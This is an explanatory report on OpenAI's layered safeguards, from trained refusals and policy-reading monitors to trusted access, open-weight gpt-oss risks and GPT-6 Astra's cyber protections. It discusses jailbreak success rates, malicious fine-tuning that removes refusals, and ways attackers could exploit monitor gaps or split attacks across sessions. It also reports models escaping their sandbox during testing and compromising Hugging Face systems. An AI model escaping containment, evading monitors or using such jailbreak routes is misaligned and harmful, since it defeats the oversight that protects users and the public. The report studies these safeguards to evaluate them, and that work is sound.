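Some business customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which OpenAI does not store the model's answers. An automated monitor still screens those answers for harmful biological and chemical information, and OpenAI can act on what it detects. But account reviewers probably have less material to review, and if a jailbreak evades the monitor, OpenAI can't find it later by searching past answers.

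OpenAI has since made delays a normal part of its products. According to its *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, an extra automated check can hold up an answer in ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex or the API. The answer continues if the check clears it. A notice about the check doesn't by itself mean the user has broken a rule. Users with a legitimate biology question can try again with a narrower request that leaves out unnecessary procedural details.

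### Trusted access

The safeguards also block people with good reasons to ask, such as scientists who have to grow a dangerous bacterium to develop a vaccine against it. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers.

OpenAI's trusted access program gives vetted users a less restricted version of the model. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it was still building the program for customers in areas such as biodefense and the life sciences. In vetting an institution, OpenAI considers its biosafety and security controls and its intended use. If OpenAI approves a vaccine laboratory, the model can give the laboratory detailed growing conditions. The model should still refuse to explain how to get a DNA order past a supplier's screening, because weaponization stays blocked for everyone.

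A user who only claims in a conversation to be a vaccine researcher does not get this exception under the Model Spec. With trusted access, OpenAI checks the claim outside the conversation, so a persuasive prompt has no effect on the check.

The model and the monitor should both withhold high-risk dual-use details from ordinary users, but neither should withhold them from an approved laboratory. For those laboratories, OpenAI depends mainly on its vetting and on the laboratory's own security. The main risk is then that a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen password misuses the access. OpenAI continues to watch for abuse, but a monitor looking for prohibited content might not notice this misuse, because most of the content is now permitted. OpenAI called the risk "minimal" in August 2025, citing strict conditions and vetting, but it had not yet introduced the program and had no results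 to support that judgment.

The later terms address this danger more directly. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity and affiliation, and restricts customers to the uses OpenAI approved. Customers must name someone to monitor insider threats and must report suspected misuse or unauthorized access within 24 hours. These terms cover OpenAI's general-purpose models. OpenAI also uses trusted access for its specialized biology model, which it announced in *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). That model has been available to eligible organizations worldwide since September 2026.

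### Hate, self-harm and other ordinary harms

For biological weapons, OpenAI publishes scores for the model, the classifier and the monitor, along with results from attacks on the whole system. For hate, harassment, sexual content, self-harm and ordinary crime, it mostly publishes scores for the model alone. The GPT-5.5 Instant card explains that OpenAI runs these tests without system-level safeguards to make sure that the model's "underlying behavior meets our safety bar".

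By that standard, GPT-5 had mixed results. On difficult conversations that resemble real use, gpt-5-thinking generally matched or beat o3. The faster gpt-5-main was significantly better than GPT-4o at handling requests about crime, which OpenAI attributes to safe-completion training, but significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content. OpenAI's researchers read the sexual answers and found the violations to be of low severity. The company released the model and promised improvements, particularly in those two categories.

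OpenAI also relied on the model's training to guard against conventional violence. It had 25 people with backgrounds in defense, intelligence and law enforcement try to plan attacks with the help of gpt-5-thinking and o3, without knowing which was which. They rated gpt-5-thinking's answers safer 65% of the time, which OpenAI attributes to both safe-completion and the level of detail in the answers. Microsoft's red team ran almost a million adversarial conversations on 18 kinds of harm and judged GPT-5 at least as safe as o3 in most of the critical categories. The team found that generic jailbreaks in a single message rarely worked, but attacks tailored to the model over several messages sometimes did, though they took a lot of effort.

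Monitors do exist for some of these harms. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published nineteen days after GPT-5's release, explains that classifiers block answers about self-harm that go against the model's training, with stronger protection for minors and people who aren't logged in. But OpenAI admits that both layers had failed. Parts of the safety training can degrade in long conversations, so a model that first points a user to a suicide hotline might, many messages later, give an answer it should have withheld. The classifiers sometimes failed to block such answers because they rated the content as less serious than it was. OpenAI was adjusting their thresholds but did not report their recall.

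Training and monitoring can therefore fail together in the conversations where protection matters most. The model's training can become less effective over a long exchange, while each message, judged separately, looks less serious than the whole conversation.

OpenAI's main response was to train the model again. Its October 2025 addendum reports the results, comparing the August 15 and October 3 versions of ChatGPT's default model. The scores below are for the not_unsafe metric.

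| Category | August 15 | October 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening hate | 0.780 | 0.791 |
| Threatening harassment | 0.653 | 0.706 |
| Sexually exploitative content | 0.785 | 0.910 |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 |
| Self-harm instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| Delusions, psychosis or mania | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.507 | 0.976 |

OpenAI had promised to target sexually exploitative content and threatening hate. Scores improved a great deal on the first but hardly at all on the second. The largest gains are in the last two rows, but these come from new tests built around conversations that existing models had handled badly. An older model was bound to score poorly on them, so the gains exaggerate the change an average user would notice.

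OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that mental health experts found 52% fewer undesired answers from the October version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in 630 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. This suggests that OpenAI had fixed at least some of the weakness that the Center for Countering Digital Hate found when it compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. However, the experts agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so the result depends a good deal on who does the rating.

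OpenAI has a practical reason to rely on training here. It estimates that only 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so even a fairly accurate monitor would flag mostly harmless ones. A monitor can also withhold a bad answer, but that does little for someone in distress, who needs a good reply that only the model can write. Even when OpenAI routes sensitive conversations to safer models, it relies on how it trained those models.

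The two approaches sometimes overlap. When GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.806 on sexual content, down from its predecessor's 0.857, OpenAI released it with an additional filter meant to keep graphic erotic content from reaching users. OpenAI did not publish a score for the filter.

### NBC News and the mini models

Two months after GPT-5's release, journalists tested OpenAI's models with a jailbreak that OpenAI had not prepared for. NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) reports how the models responded to one simple prompt combined with harmful questions, including some about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

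| Model | Share of attempts in which the jailbreak worked |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0% (0 of 20) |
| GPT-5-mini | 49% |
| o4-mini | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | 97.2% (243 of 250) |

GPT-5's result is encouraging but rests on only 20 attempts. A model that failed 10% of the time would still have a 12% chance of refusing all 20. The mini model's result matters in ordinary use because ChatGPT switched users to GPT-5-mini when they reached their message limit, so an attacker could reach the weaker model by sending enough messages. For free users, the limit was then ten messages in five hours.

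The 49% figure covers many subjects, including bank fraud, and NBC News doesn't break it down by subject. It therefore isn't a failure rate for the biology monitor, which would not have been screening for fraud, explosives or nuclear weapons. ChatGPT also had two mini models, and OpenAI lists only gpt-5-thinking-mini among the models the monitors cover. If NBC News tested that one, its results contrast sharply with the model's score of 0.936 on OpenAI's biology prompts, and show that a good score on a fixed set of prompts can be a poor guide to how a model handles a new jailbreak.

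Abdullahi (2025), in *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions*, saw a worrying gap between OpenAI's safety goals and its models' resistance to deliberate misuse. The criticism applies more to the smaller and older models than to GPT-5 itself. It also applies more to OpenAI than to its competitors, since the latest major versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok all refused to answer questions about weapons when NBC News tried the same jailbreak on them.

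OpenAI replied that asking for help with mass harm violates its usage policies, that it may ban users who keep doing so, and that it constantly refines its models and invites people to report vulnerabilities. Bans are a safeguard for o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, which people reach through OpenAI's own services, but not for the two gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer.

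## August to October 2025: open-weight models that OpenAI cannot monitor

On August 5, 2025, two days before GPT-5, OpenAI released two open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers a network learns in training, and run or alter the model. The larger model fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics chip, and the smaller one needs 16 gigabytes of memory, about as much as an ordinary laptop has.

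When people run gpt-oss on their own computers, OpenAI never sees the conversation, so it can't block an answer, ban the user or patch a jailbreak. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that determined attackers could train the models to stop refusing, and that OpenAI could not then revoke their access. OpenAI called the document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people will build the systems around these models.

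### What protection is left

OpenAI could still add safeguards before releasing the models. It reused GPT-4o's filters to remove some material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from the pretraining data, and it used deliberative alignment to teach the models to refuse. It also trained them to follow the usual order of authority among system, developer and user messages.

The trained behavior is about as good as that of o4-mini, which OpenAI runs on its own servers. The first four rows below give not_unsafe scores on difficult conversations that resemble real use, and the fifth gives the same measure on known jailbreaks. The last row shows how often the model obeyed a system message when a user tried to override it.

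| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent illicit requests | 0.692 | 0.656 | 0.658 |
| Violent illicit requests | 0.817 | 0.744 | 0.845 |
| Threatening harassment | 0.832 | 0.819 | 0.695 |
| Self-harm instructions | 0.910 | 0.899 | 0.901 |
| StrongREJECT jailbreaks, nonviolent crime | 0.979 | 0.960 | 0.980 |
| Resisting a user's attempt to override the system message | 0.780 | 0.639 | 0.917 |

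The larger model broke OpenAI's policy in about 31% of the difficult conversations on nonviolent crime. In ChatGPT, another safeguard might catch some of those answers, but on a private computer there is none unless the person running the model has added one. The StrongREJECT scores were much better, but they did not predict how well a simple jailbreak would work. NBC News later used one on both gpt-oss models, and it almost always succeeded.

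OpenAI tells developers who use gpt-oss that they may need extra safeguards to match the system-level protections in its own products. They can't rely too heavily on a system message that tells the model to resist jailbreaks, because gpt-oss is worse than o4-mini at obeying such messages when a user tries to override them. They can, however, train the model further to resist the jailbreaks they encounter. OpenAI also advises them to filter or summarize the chain of thought before showing it to users. OpenAI had avoided directly rewarding or penalizing the chain of thought, partly so that developers could monitor it for signs of misbehavior.

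This advice is useful to a company building a homework app, but it doesn't stop an attacker who downloads the model, because the attacker is then the developer who would have to follow it.

### Simulating a capable attacker

OpenAI therefore tested what the larger model could do if somebody deliberately made it more dangerous. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assume an attacker who has technical skill, good training software, specialized data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but can't build a comparable model from scratch.

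The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0%, and its scores on general tests held steady. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with web access, and another in cybersecurity.

OpenAI compared the results with those of three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and of o3, which it had rated below High. It used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests in the biology comparison, and the ordinary version, which refused only 0.7% of the time, in the cybersecurity one.

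In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and did worse on OpenAI's three other tests. For one of these, the new TroubleshootingBench, scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 procedures that they had used themselves and that aren't available online, then introduced errors for the model to find. Every model scored below 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

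On four of SecureBio's automated tests, the altered model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access. But in a wider assessment that included design tasks and manual red-teaming, SecureBio judged it less reliable and less thorough than o3.

The altered model was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology, though often by a small margin. On long questions about creating a biological threat, its differences from the other three models were within the margin of error. When gpt-oss had neither the extra training nor web access, at least one existing open model matched or nearly matched it on most tests.

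The cybersecurity training achieved little. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the altered model scored 3 percentage points below o3. In five simulated networks that required a chain of attack steps, no model completed any scenario unaided. Most of the gain in biology had come from removing refusals and from web access, but neither helped here. gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, and the altered model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the altered model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of them. That many tries might be practical for someone searching through public code in private, but would be conspicuous on a live system.

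### Why OpenAI judged the release acceptable

OpenAI gave two reasons for releasing the models. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b stayed below the High capability threshold in biology and cybersecurity even after the malicious training. OpenAI also argued that the release would add little to what an attacker could do, because comparable open models already existed.

The first argument doesn't depend on refusals, since the researchers had removed them. It doesn't depend much on the data filtering either. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI had cut several biology-related datasets by about half for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, yet the two models did about equally well in biology once both had stopped refusing. The models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cut, but it gives no sign that the cut made gpt-oss safer. OpenAI's argument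 for releasing the models was that they weren't capable enough to pose a serious risk, which was also its argument for o3. Unlike with gpt-oss, OpenAI could have added a stronger monitor to o3 later if the rating had turned out to be wrong.

The rating also had less room for error than the comparison with o3 suggests. Two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI took the precaution of treating gpt-5-thinking as High, although it was only about as capable as o3 in biology. If models of about o3's ability deserved such caution, a downloadable model slightly below them deserved some too. The better evidence for the release is that the altered model was weak at finding errors in laboratory procedures, a skill closer to what a novice would need.

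The second argument is sound for a single release, and the comparison even makes the other models look less dangerous, because the researchers didn't give them the same malicious training. But every developer can make the same argument. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could carry open models to High or Critical. They also concede that they may have missed some of gpt-oss's potential, because their training data were limited and their tools simple. An attacker can apply better methods to the same weights years from now.

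OpenAI asked SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the study. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. One recommendation it declined was to measure how much the open model would help an attacker who uses a stronger hosted model for most of the work and the open model only for the steps that the hosted one refuses. OpenAI replied that its hosted models seldom refuse the harmless stand-in tasks used in most of the tests, so the result would reveal little about real attacks. This is a fair point about the tests, but the risk from combining the two models remains unmeasured.

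In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that frontier models were solidly below High in cybersecurity. Thirteen months later, OpenAI rated Astra Critical. The 2025 argument would not work for an open model that reached High after malicious training. Refusals would fail as a safeguard because people can train them away, and OpenAI could not monitor or vet the users. Wallace and colleagues call for new methods that stop people from training a model toward certain tasks, and for more investment in society's defenses against biological and cyber attacks. OpenAI's list of releases from July 9 to November 4, 2026 includes no new open-weight model.

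### A classifier that reads the policy

Developers who wanted to put a monitor around gpt-oss could use OpenAI's moderation endpoint, but its categories are fixed. On October 29, 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight classifiers fine-tuned from the two gpt-oss models. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a developer gives the model a written policy along with the content to check. The model reasons about how the policy applies and returns a judgment, and the developer can read the reasoning. An ordinary classifier instead learns from thousands of labeled examples and is never given the policy behind the labels.

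Video game forums are one of the uses OpenAI suggests for the classifier. Suppose a forum's policy is "Flag any post that explains how to cheat," and the classifier flags a post with a code for unlimited ammunition in the game's story mode. The moderators decide that cheating in story mode hurts nobody, so they add the sentence "Allow cheats that work only in story mode." The next time the classifier checks the post, it reads the new sentence and should let the post through, with no change to its weights. With an ordinary classifier, the moderators would have had to relabel their examples and retrain it.

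The developer still has to write a good policy. *AprielGuard* (2025), a paper on a competing classifier, notes that gpt-oss-safeguard comes with no default policy, so the researchers supplied their own for the comparison. A poor result can therefore come from the policy, the model or both. In March 2026, OpenAI published ready-made policies on six risks to teenagers, including dangerous challenges, harmful body ideals and romantic roleplay. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) calls them a starting point, to be combined with other safeguards, and says they don't contain everything in OpenAI's internal policies.

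### Accuracy and cost

OpenAI tested the classifiers against general-purpose models and against Safety Reasoner, the internal tool they are based on. The figures come from *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). For the first column, a model judged each text under several policies at once, and OpenAI counted the result as correct only if every judgment was right. The other columns show F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, on OpenAI's 2022 moderation test set and on ToxicChat, a public set of messages to a chatbot.

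| Model | All policies judged correctly | 2022 test set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The scores in the first column are less alarming given that a model has to judge every policy correctly. A model that judged each of five policies correctly 87% of the time, independently, would get all five right only about half the time (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies. The special training clearly helped, since gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored almost 14 points higher than the model it came from.

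The table doesn't include an ordinary classifier, which is a strange omission because gpt-oss-safeguard is meant as an alternative to one. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and recommends training one for more complex risks. It recommends gpt-oss-safeguard when a risk is new or changing, when examples are scarce, or when a careful judgment matters more than a fast one.

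The classifier also takes time and computing power to reason about each message, so a large platform would struggle to run it on everything. Developers can first use a model that needs less computation to pick out the content worth checking, as OpenAI does.

The models may also be vulnerable to manipulation. OpenAI tested whether a user could trick them into writing a phrase that the developer had forbidden. The larger model resisted 78.9% of the time, down from 90.9% before it became a classifier, and the smaller one resisted 43.9% of the time, down from 66.1%. OpenAI considers this less important because users aren't supposed to chat with these models. But attackers can also put instructions to a classifier in the text it reads, and OpenAI's report includes no test of that kind of attack.

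*SafePro* (2026), an outside test of whether safeguards recognize unsafe instructions to AI agents doing professional work, had less encouraging results. With a policy written for the test, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had a detection accuracy of 50.5%, compared with 10.9% for Qwen3Guard, a classifier with fixed policies. Such a policy evidently helps a great deal, but a monitor that misses about half of the unsafe instructions can't be the main protection.

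### Safety Reasoner

With the release, OpenAI described Safety Reasoner, its internal tool, in some detail for the first time. OpenAI trained it through reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when its judgment under a policy matched that of human experts. OpenAI can change the policy faster than it could retrain a classifier. When it launches a new product, it often begins with a strict policy and a lot of computing power, then adjusts the policy as it learns how people use the product.

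Safety Reasoner checks images and videos from OpenAI's image generator and its Sora 2 video model step by step, and can block them while they are being made. For biology and self-harm, it reviews content selected by small classifiers like those behind the moderation endpoint. OpenAI lists GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent among the systems Safety Reasoner protects, so it appears to be the reasoning monitor described in their system cards. It sometimes runs in the background so that users don't have to wait, and they may therefore see unsafe content before OpenAI steps in.

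In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power. OpenAI doesn't say which launches reached that level.

### The same skill in the model and the monitor

OpenAI's reasoning models and its main monitor now both work by reasoning about written policy. Deliberative alignment trains the model to recall the policy, while Safety Reasoner receives the policy as input. If the model fails to recall a rule, or a jailbreak diverts it from one, the monitor can still apply that rule. But a gap in the policy affects both, as with the biology taxonomy, and both may misinterpret the same passage. The small classifier that runs before the monitor can't correct these errors, because it only selects what the monitor will review.

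*SafePyramid*, a 2026 benchmark, shows which policies are easy for models to misread. Zhang, He and colleagues paired 1,000 conversations with policies that averaged about 16 to 33 rules, and asked models to list every rule that a conversation broke, usually about six. In the easiest version, each rule stood alone. The next added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest restated everything in terms of an invented framework that the models couldn't have seen in training. The table shows how often models got the whole list exactly right.

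| Model and method | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

This is a strict standard, and a monitor that only has to decide whether to block an answer can get some rules wrong and still make the right decision. Other AI models wrote and labeled most of the test, though human experts agreed with over 90% of the labels they reviewed.

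All ten general-purpose models in the study, from OpenAI and nine other companies, did worse as the policies became more complex. Many also made similar mistakes, matching keywords without checking who had said something or whether the speaker was rejecting it, and applying exceptions too readily. On the game forum, a model might allow a post because it contains the words "story mode", even though the post goes on to explain how to use the same code against other players. An attacker could exploit this weakness in both a model and its monitor by mentioning a circumstance the policy exempts.

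That doesn't prove that two models fail on the same conversations, and the results for GPT-5 suggest that they often don't. The monitor would have blocked all 58 real jailbreaks that OpenAI reviewed from the Gray Swan campaign, though each had worked on the model. The biology policy may be unusually easy to apply consistently, because it bars detailed help whatever purpose the user gives. Policies with more exceptions, such as those on crime or self-harm, leave more room for two models to misread them in the same way, and OpenAI hasn't published a comparable test for them.

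Developers can reduce the risk by having the monitor check one rule at a time. When each check included the relevant exceptions and conditions, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b's score rose from 2.0% to 42.3%, but this takes about 29 checks per conversation instead of one, and someone has to work out beforehand which rules affect each other. The risk of shared errors is probably greatest for a developer who runs gpt-oss with gpt-oss-safeguard as its monitor, because gpt-oss-safeguard is a retrained copy of gpt-oss. An ordinary classifier trained on human labels would be harder to update but less likely to repeat the model's mistakes in reasoning.

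## 2026: biology and cyber safeguards from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI changed its safeguards little in the months after GPT-5. Its *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), published that December with GPT-5.2, described the company's approach as "largely the same" as before. OpenAI then made bigger changes to address cybersecurity risks. In February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High capability in cybersecurity. GPT-5.4 Thinking followed on March 5 as the first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability.

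### GPT-5.4's cyber safeguards

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), GPT-5.4 did well enough on three screening tests that the company couldn't rule out that it had reached High. One test involved carrying out complete attacks on simulated networks, and GPT-5.4 succeeded at least once in 11 of 15 scenarios.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 to help as much as possible with dual-use security questions, but to refuse or redirect requests for malware, credential theft or chains of exploits. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software to make the software do something its owner doesn't want. On difficult conversations from real use, GPT-5.4 scored 0.978 on the not_unsafe metric, up from GPT-5.2's 0.966. On synthetic conversations, it scored 0.987, down from 0.993.

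OpenAI paired the model with a cyber version of its two-tier biology monitor, but blocked messages more selectively. It blocked high-risk messages from customers whose conversations it does not store, unless they had joined its program for vetted security users. Where it does store conversations, it monitored usage and acted against malicious accounts later. This is presumably because OpenAI can't review a conversation it never kept, so it has to stop the message immediately.

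For many other users, the trained refusals were probably the only layer that could stop a first harmful request. This arrangement is easier to defend for hacking than for biology, because an intrusion usually takes many steps, which gives reviewers time to notice. But OpenAI didn't report the new monitor's recall or precision, so readers couldn't judge how much misuse the reviewers would see.

OpenAI also estimated how often training fails in ordinary use. It had GPT-5.4 write a new final answer for past conversations, then graded the results. It estimated that without any other safeguard, 99.9534% of answers would comply with its harassment policy and about one in 2,100 would violate it. Most conversations have nothing to do with harassment, so this figure doesn't measure how well the model handles harmful requests.

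### When attack and defense use the same steps

Suppose a user gives the model an image viewer's source code and a file that crashes it, and asks whether the crash could let someone take over the computer. The viewer's developer would need to know this to decide how urgently to fix the flaw, while a criminal would need to know it to break into other people's computers. The model would write the same proof of concept for either of them, a small exploit that shows the flaw is real. Whether this is misuse depends on who will run the code, on whose machine and with whose permission, and the answer contains none of that information.

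Under its biology policy, OpenAI withholds detailed help from everyone it hasn't vetted. It allows more in cybersecurity because nearly every company has software to defend, while only a few laboratories need to grow a dangerous bacterium. A similar rule for hacking would leave many defenders without help. OpenAI's cyber taxonomy treats educational and other legitimate work as low-risk. It classifies complex exploitation, large-scale scanning and automated searches for flaws as high-risk dual use, and stealing data from someone else's system or running malware on it as harmful.

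The policy also relies again on judging intent, which safe-completion training was supposed to make less important. OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 to "refuse requests with harmful intent", but an attacker can hide that intent or divide an operation into steps that each look harmless. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a user could combine permitted steps across sessions, accounts and products. A monitor that judges one answer at a time might allow every step.

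OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program, launched with GPT-5.3-Codex, gives verified defenders high-risk dual-use help that other users don't get. This makes their accounts more valuable to steal. Individual members must turn on extra account security before they can use Daybreak Blue, a less restricted configuration for defensive work.

### Jailbreaks and activation classifiers before Astra

When OpenAI released Astra, it published results from a jailbreak test that also covered GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Other AI models had written the test prompts to get past GPT models' safety training, and OpenAI ran the test without monitors. The table shows how often each model refused to give unsafe help. GPT-6 Luna is the fastest and cheapest model in Astra's family.

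| Subject of the jailbreak | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk biology | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 73.8% |
| Severe biology | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 73.0% |
| Severe violence | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 87.5% |

The comparison is unfair to the older models because OpenAI designed the prompts to defeat them. Training on these attacks is less likely to explain Astra's scores, because half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training.

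Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only about one in ten requests that used these jailbreaks, whereas its answers to ordinary severe biology prompts were safe 94.3% of the time in a separate test. If an attacker had found such a jailbreak, preventing misuse depended almost entirely on the monitors.

OpenAI had concentrated on the monitors for GPT-5.6. It added activation classifiers, which detect signs in the model's internal activity that harmful content is coming. When one does, the system stops showing the answer while a separate check examines the content. If the content is harmful, the system blocks it, and otherwise the answer continues. This addresses a weakness in GPT-5's safeguards, which could let a user read part of an answer before the check finished.

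Activation classifiers share features of both model training and separate monitors. OpenAI can adjust a classifier without changing the model, but it has to train a new one for each model because activation patterns differ between models. OpenAI uses them to pause answers only in higher-risk cases.

For Astra, by contrast, OpenAI said it had invested further in the model itself. The share of the cyber jailbreaks that succeeded against trained refusals alone fell from 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra.

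### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's monitors had mostly dealt with users who wanted to cause harm, but in July 2026 the company disclosed an incident that involved no such user. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox during testing and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models, which did not include Astra, were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks.

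OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards as part of the testing procedure, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The company said tests it ran afterward led it to believe those safeguards would have prevented the incident.

This may well be true, but it is weak evidence that the safeguards can handle a model that oversteps its instructions. In ExploitGym, the model's task is to write exploits, and OpenAI designed its production safeguards partly to stop people from getting exploits. The safeguards might have prevented the incident simply by blocking that task, without being able to distinguish the attack OpenAI had authorized from the one it hadn't. OpenAI's September announcement gave no figures for the later tests.

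The incident also shows a limit of any safeguard designed for the public. To learn how dangerous a model is, OpenAI has to let it attempt dangerous things, often with its filters off, and a filter that would have worked in ChatGPT gives no protection when it is turned off for a test.

### What the Critical rating adds

The Preparedness Framework requires protection during development once a model reaches the Critical level. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI concluded on August 6 that it couldn't rule out this level for Astra and announced the finding the next day.

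To test this, OpenAI's experts had Astra try to break into a widely used browser and an operating system, without giving it any ideas. Astra broke into a browser build after 29 hours. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. It gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

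Irregular, an outside security lab, found a large improvement but less extreme abilities than OpenAI did. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in one of Irregular's test sets, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own results still justify the Critical rating, since the framework is based on what a model can do under favorable conditions.

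During development, OpenAI has no customer to vet and no account to close. Its researchers may also work with versions of a model that don't refuse. It therefore has to rely on containing the model and watching what it does. OpenAI tightened both after the incident:

- It isolated programs that run code written by a model, and restricted their access to the internet. One compromised program should not be enough to reach the internet or OpenAI's other networks.
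- It encrypted saved versions of Astra and limited who could use them.
- It extended monitoring to all work in which Astra uses tools. Before the incident, OpenAI had concentrated on its internal coding agents and its largest reinforcement learning runs, and had not monitored every run that used tools.
- It required new versions of Astra to pass alignment tests before employees could use them as coding agents, and then restricted their use for an initial period.

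OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes after the monitoring system flags suspicious activity. If the staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alert is false, they are supposed to pause the work. Dangerous activity could therefore continue for an hour. Astra needed much longer than that to develop its attacks, but a model that already had a working exploit could do serious damage in an hour, so the isolation has to contain the model until someone intervenes.

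The stricter rules slowed development. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until August 28. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause and further safety work had set Astra back by some weeks.

### A cyber request to Astra

OpenAI released Astra on September 3 with several layers of safeguards between ordinary users and the model's most dangerous abilities. These safeguards would apply, for example, if someone outside the trusted access program asked Astra to find an unknown flaw in a browser and write an exploit for it.

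1. OpenAI's assessment of the account affects how readily the model refuses. For a user whom OpenAI considers higher-risk, Astra applies a stricter boundary and refuses most dual-use security requests that it would normally accept.
2. Astra decides whether to help. Its training should lead it to refuse disallowed requests, including disguised ones.
3. If Astra starts to answer, an activation classifier may pause the text while another check examines it.
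4. The two-tier monitor scans the messages and can block the answer under OpenAI's cyber taxonomy.
5. If Astra is using tools, a different monitor reads its reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding the user's instructions. This monitor can pause or end the task.
6. If the user keeps trying, automated systems and sometimes human reviewers examine the account. OpenAI may then restrict or ban it.

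The reasoning monitor has a broader task than it had in 2025, when OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent and built its monitor around the same limits. OpenAI now also uses the monitor to block some high-risk dual-use help that it has not trained the model to refuse, such as large-scale searches for software flaws. This division makes sense when permission depends on the user, because OpenAI can relax the monitor for a vetted company without training a separate model. However, the monitor is the only safeguard when ordinary users make these requests.

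The misalignment monitor in the fifth step has gaps. It runs alongside the agent, so a harmful action can take place before the monitor intervenes. OpenAI doesn't apply it to Astra in an older developer interface, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. Some requests through a newer interface carry no lasting conversation identifier, so OpenAI can monitor them individually but can't link them to one another or pause the conversation automatically.

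In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it did not rely solely on ChatGPT agent's training for safety, and its position has not changed. It now describes refusal as "only one layer of our safety stack" and calls training a strong safeguard alongside monitors, access controls and enforcement. For harm that the model causes unprompted, however, OpenAI says there is "no substitute for" the model's underlying alignment, and it describes monitoring mainly as a way to see misbehavior and as additional protection.

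### The legitimate work that OpenAI blocks

OpenAI acknowledges that these safeguards can slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security. They may also affect tasks with no obvious connection to hacking, as well as long-running agents. If the misalignment monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the API stops.

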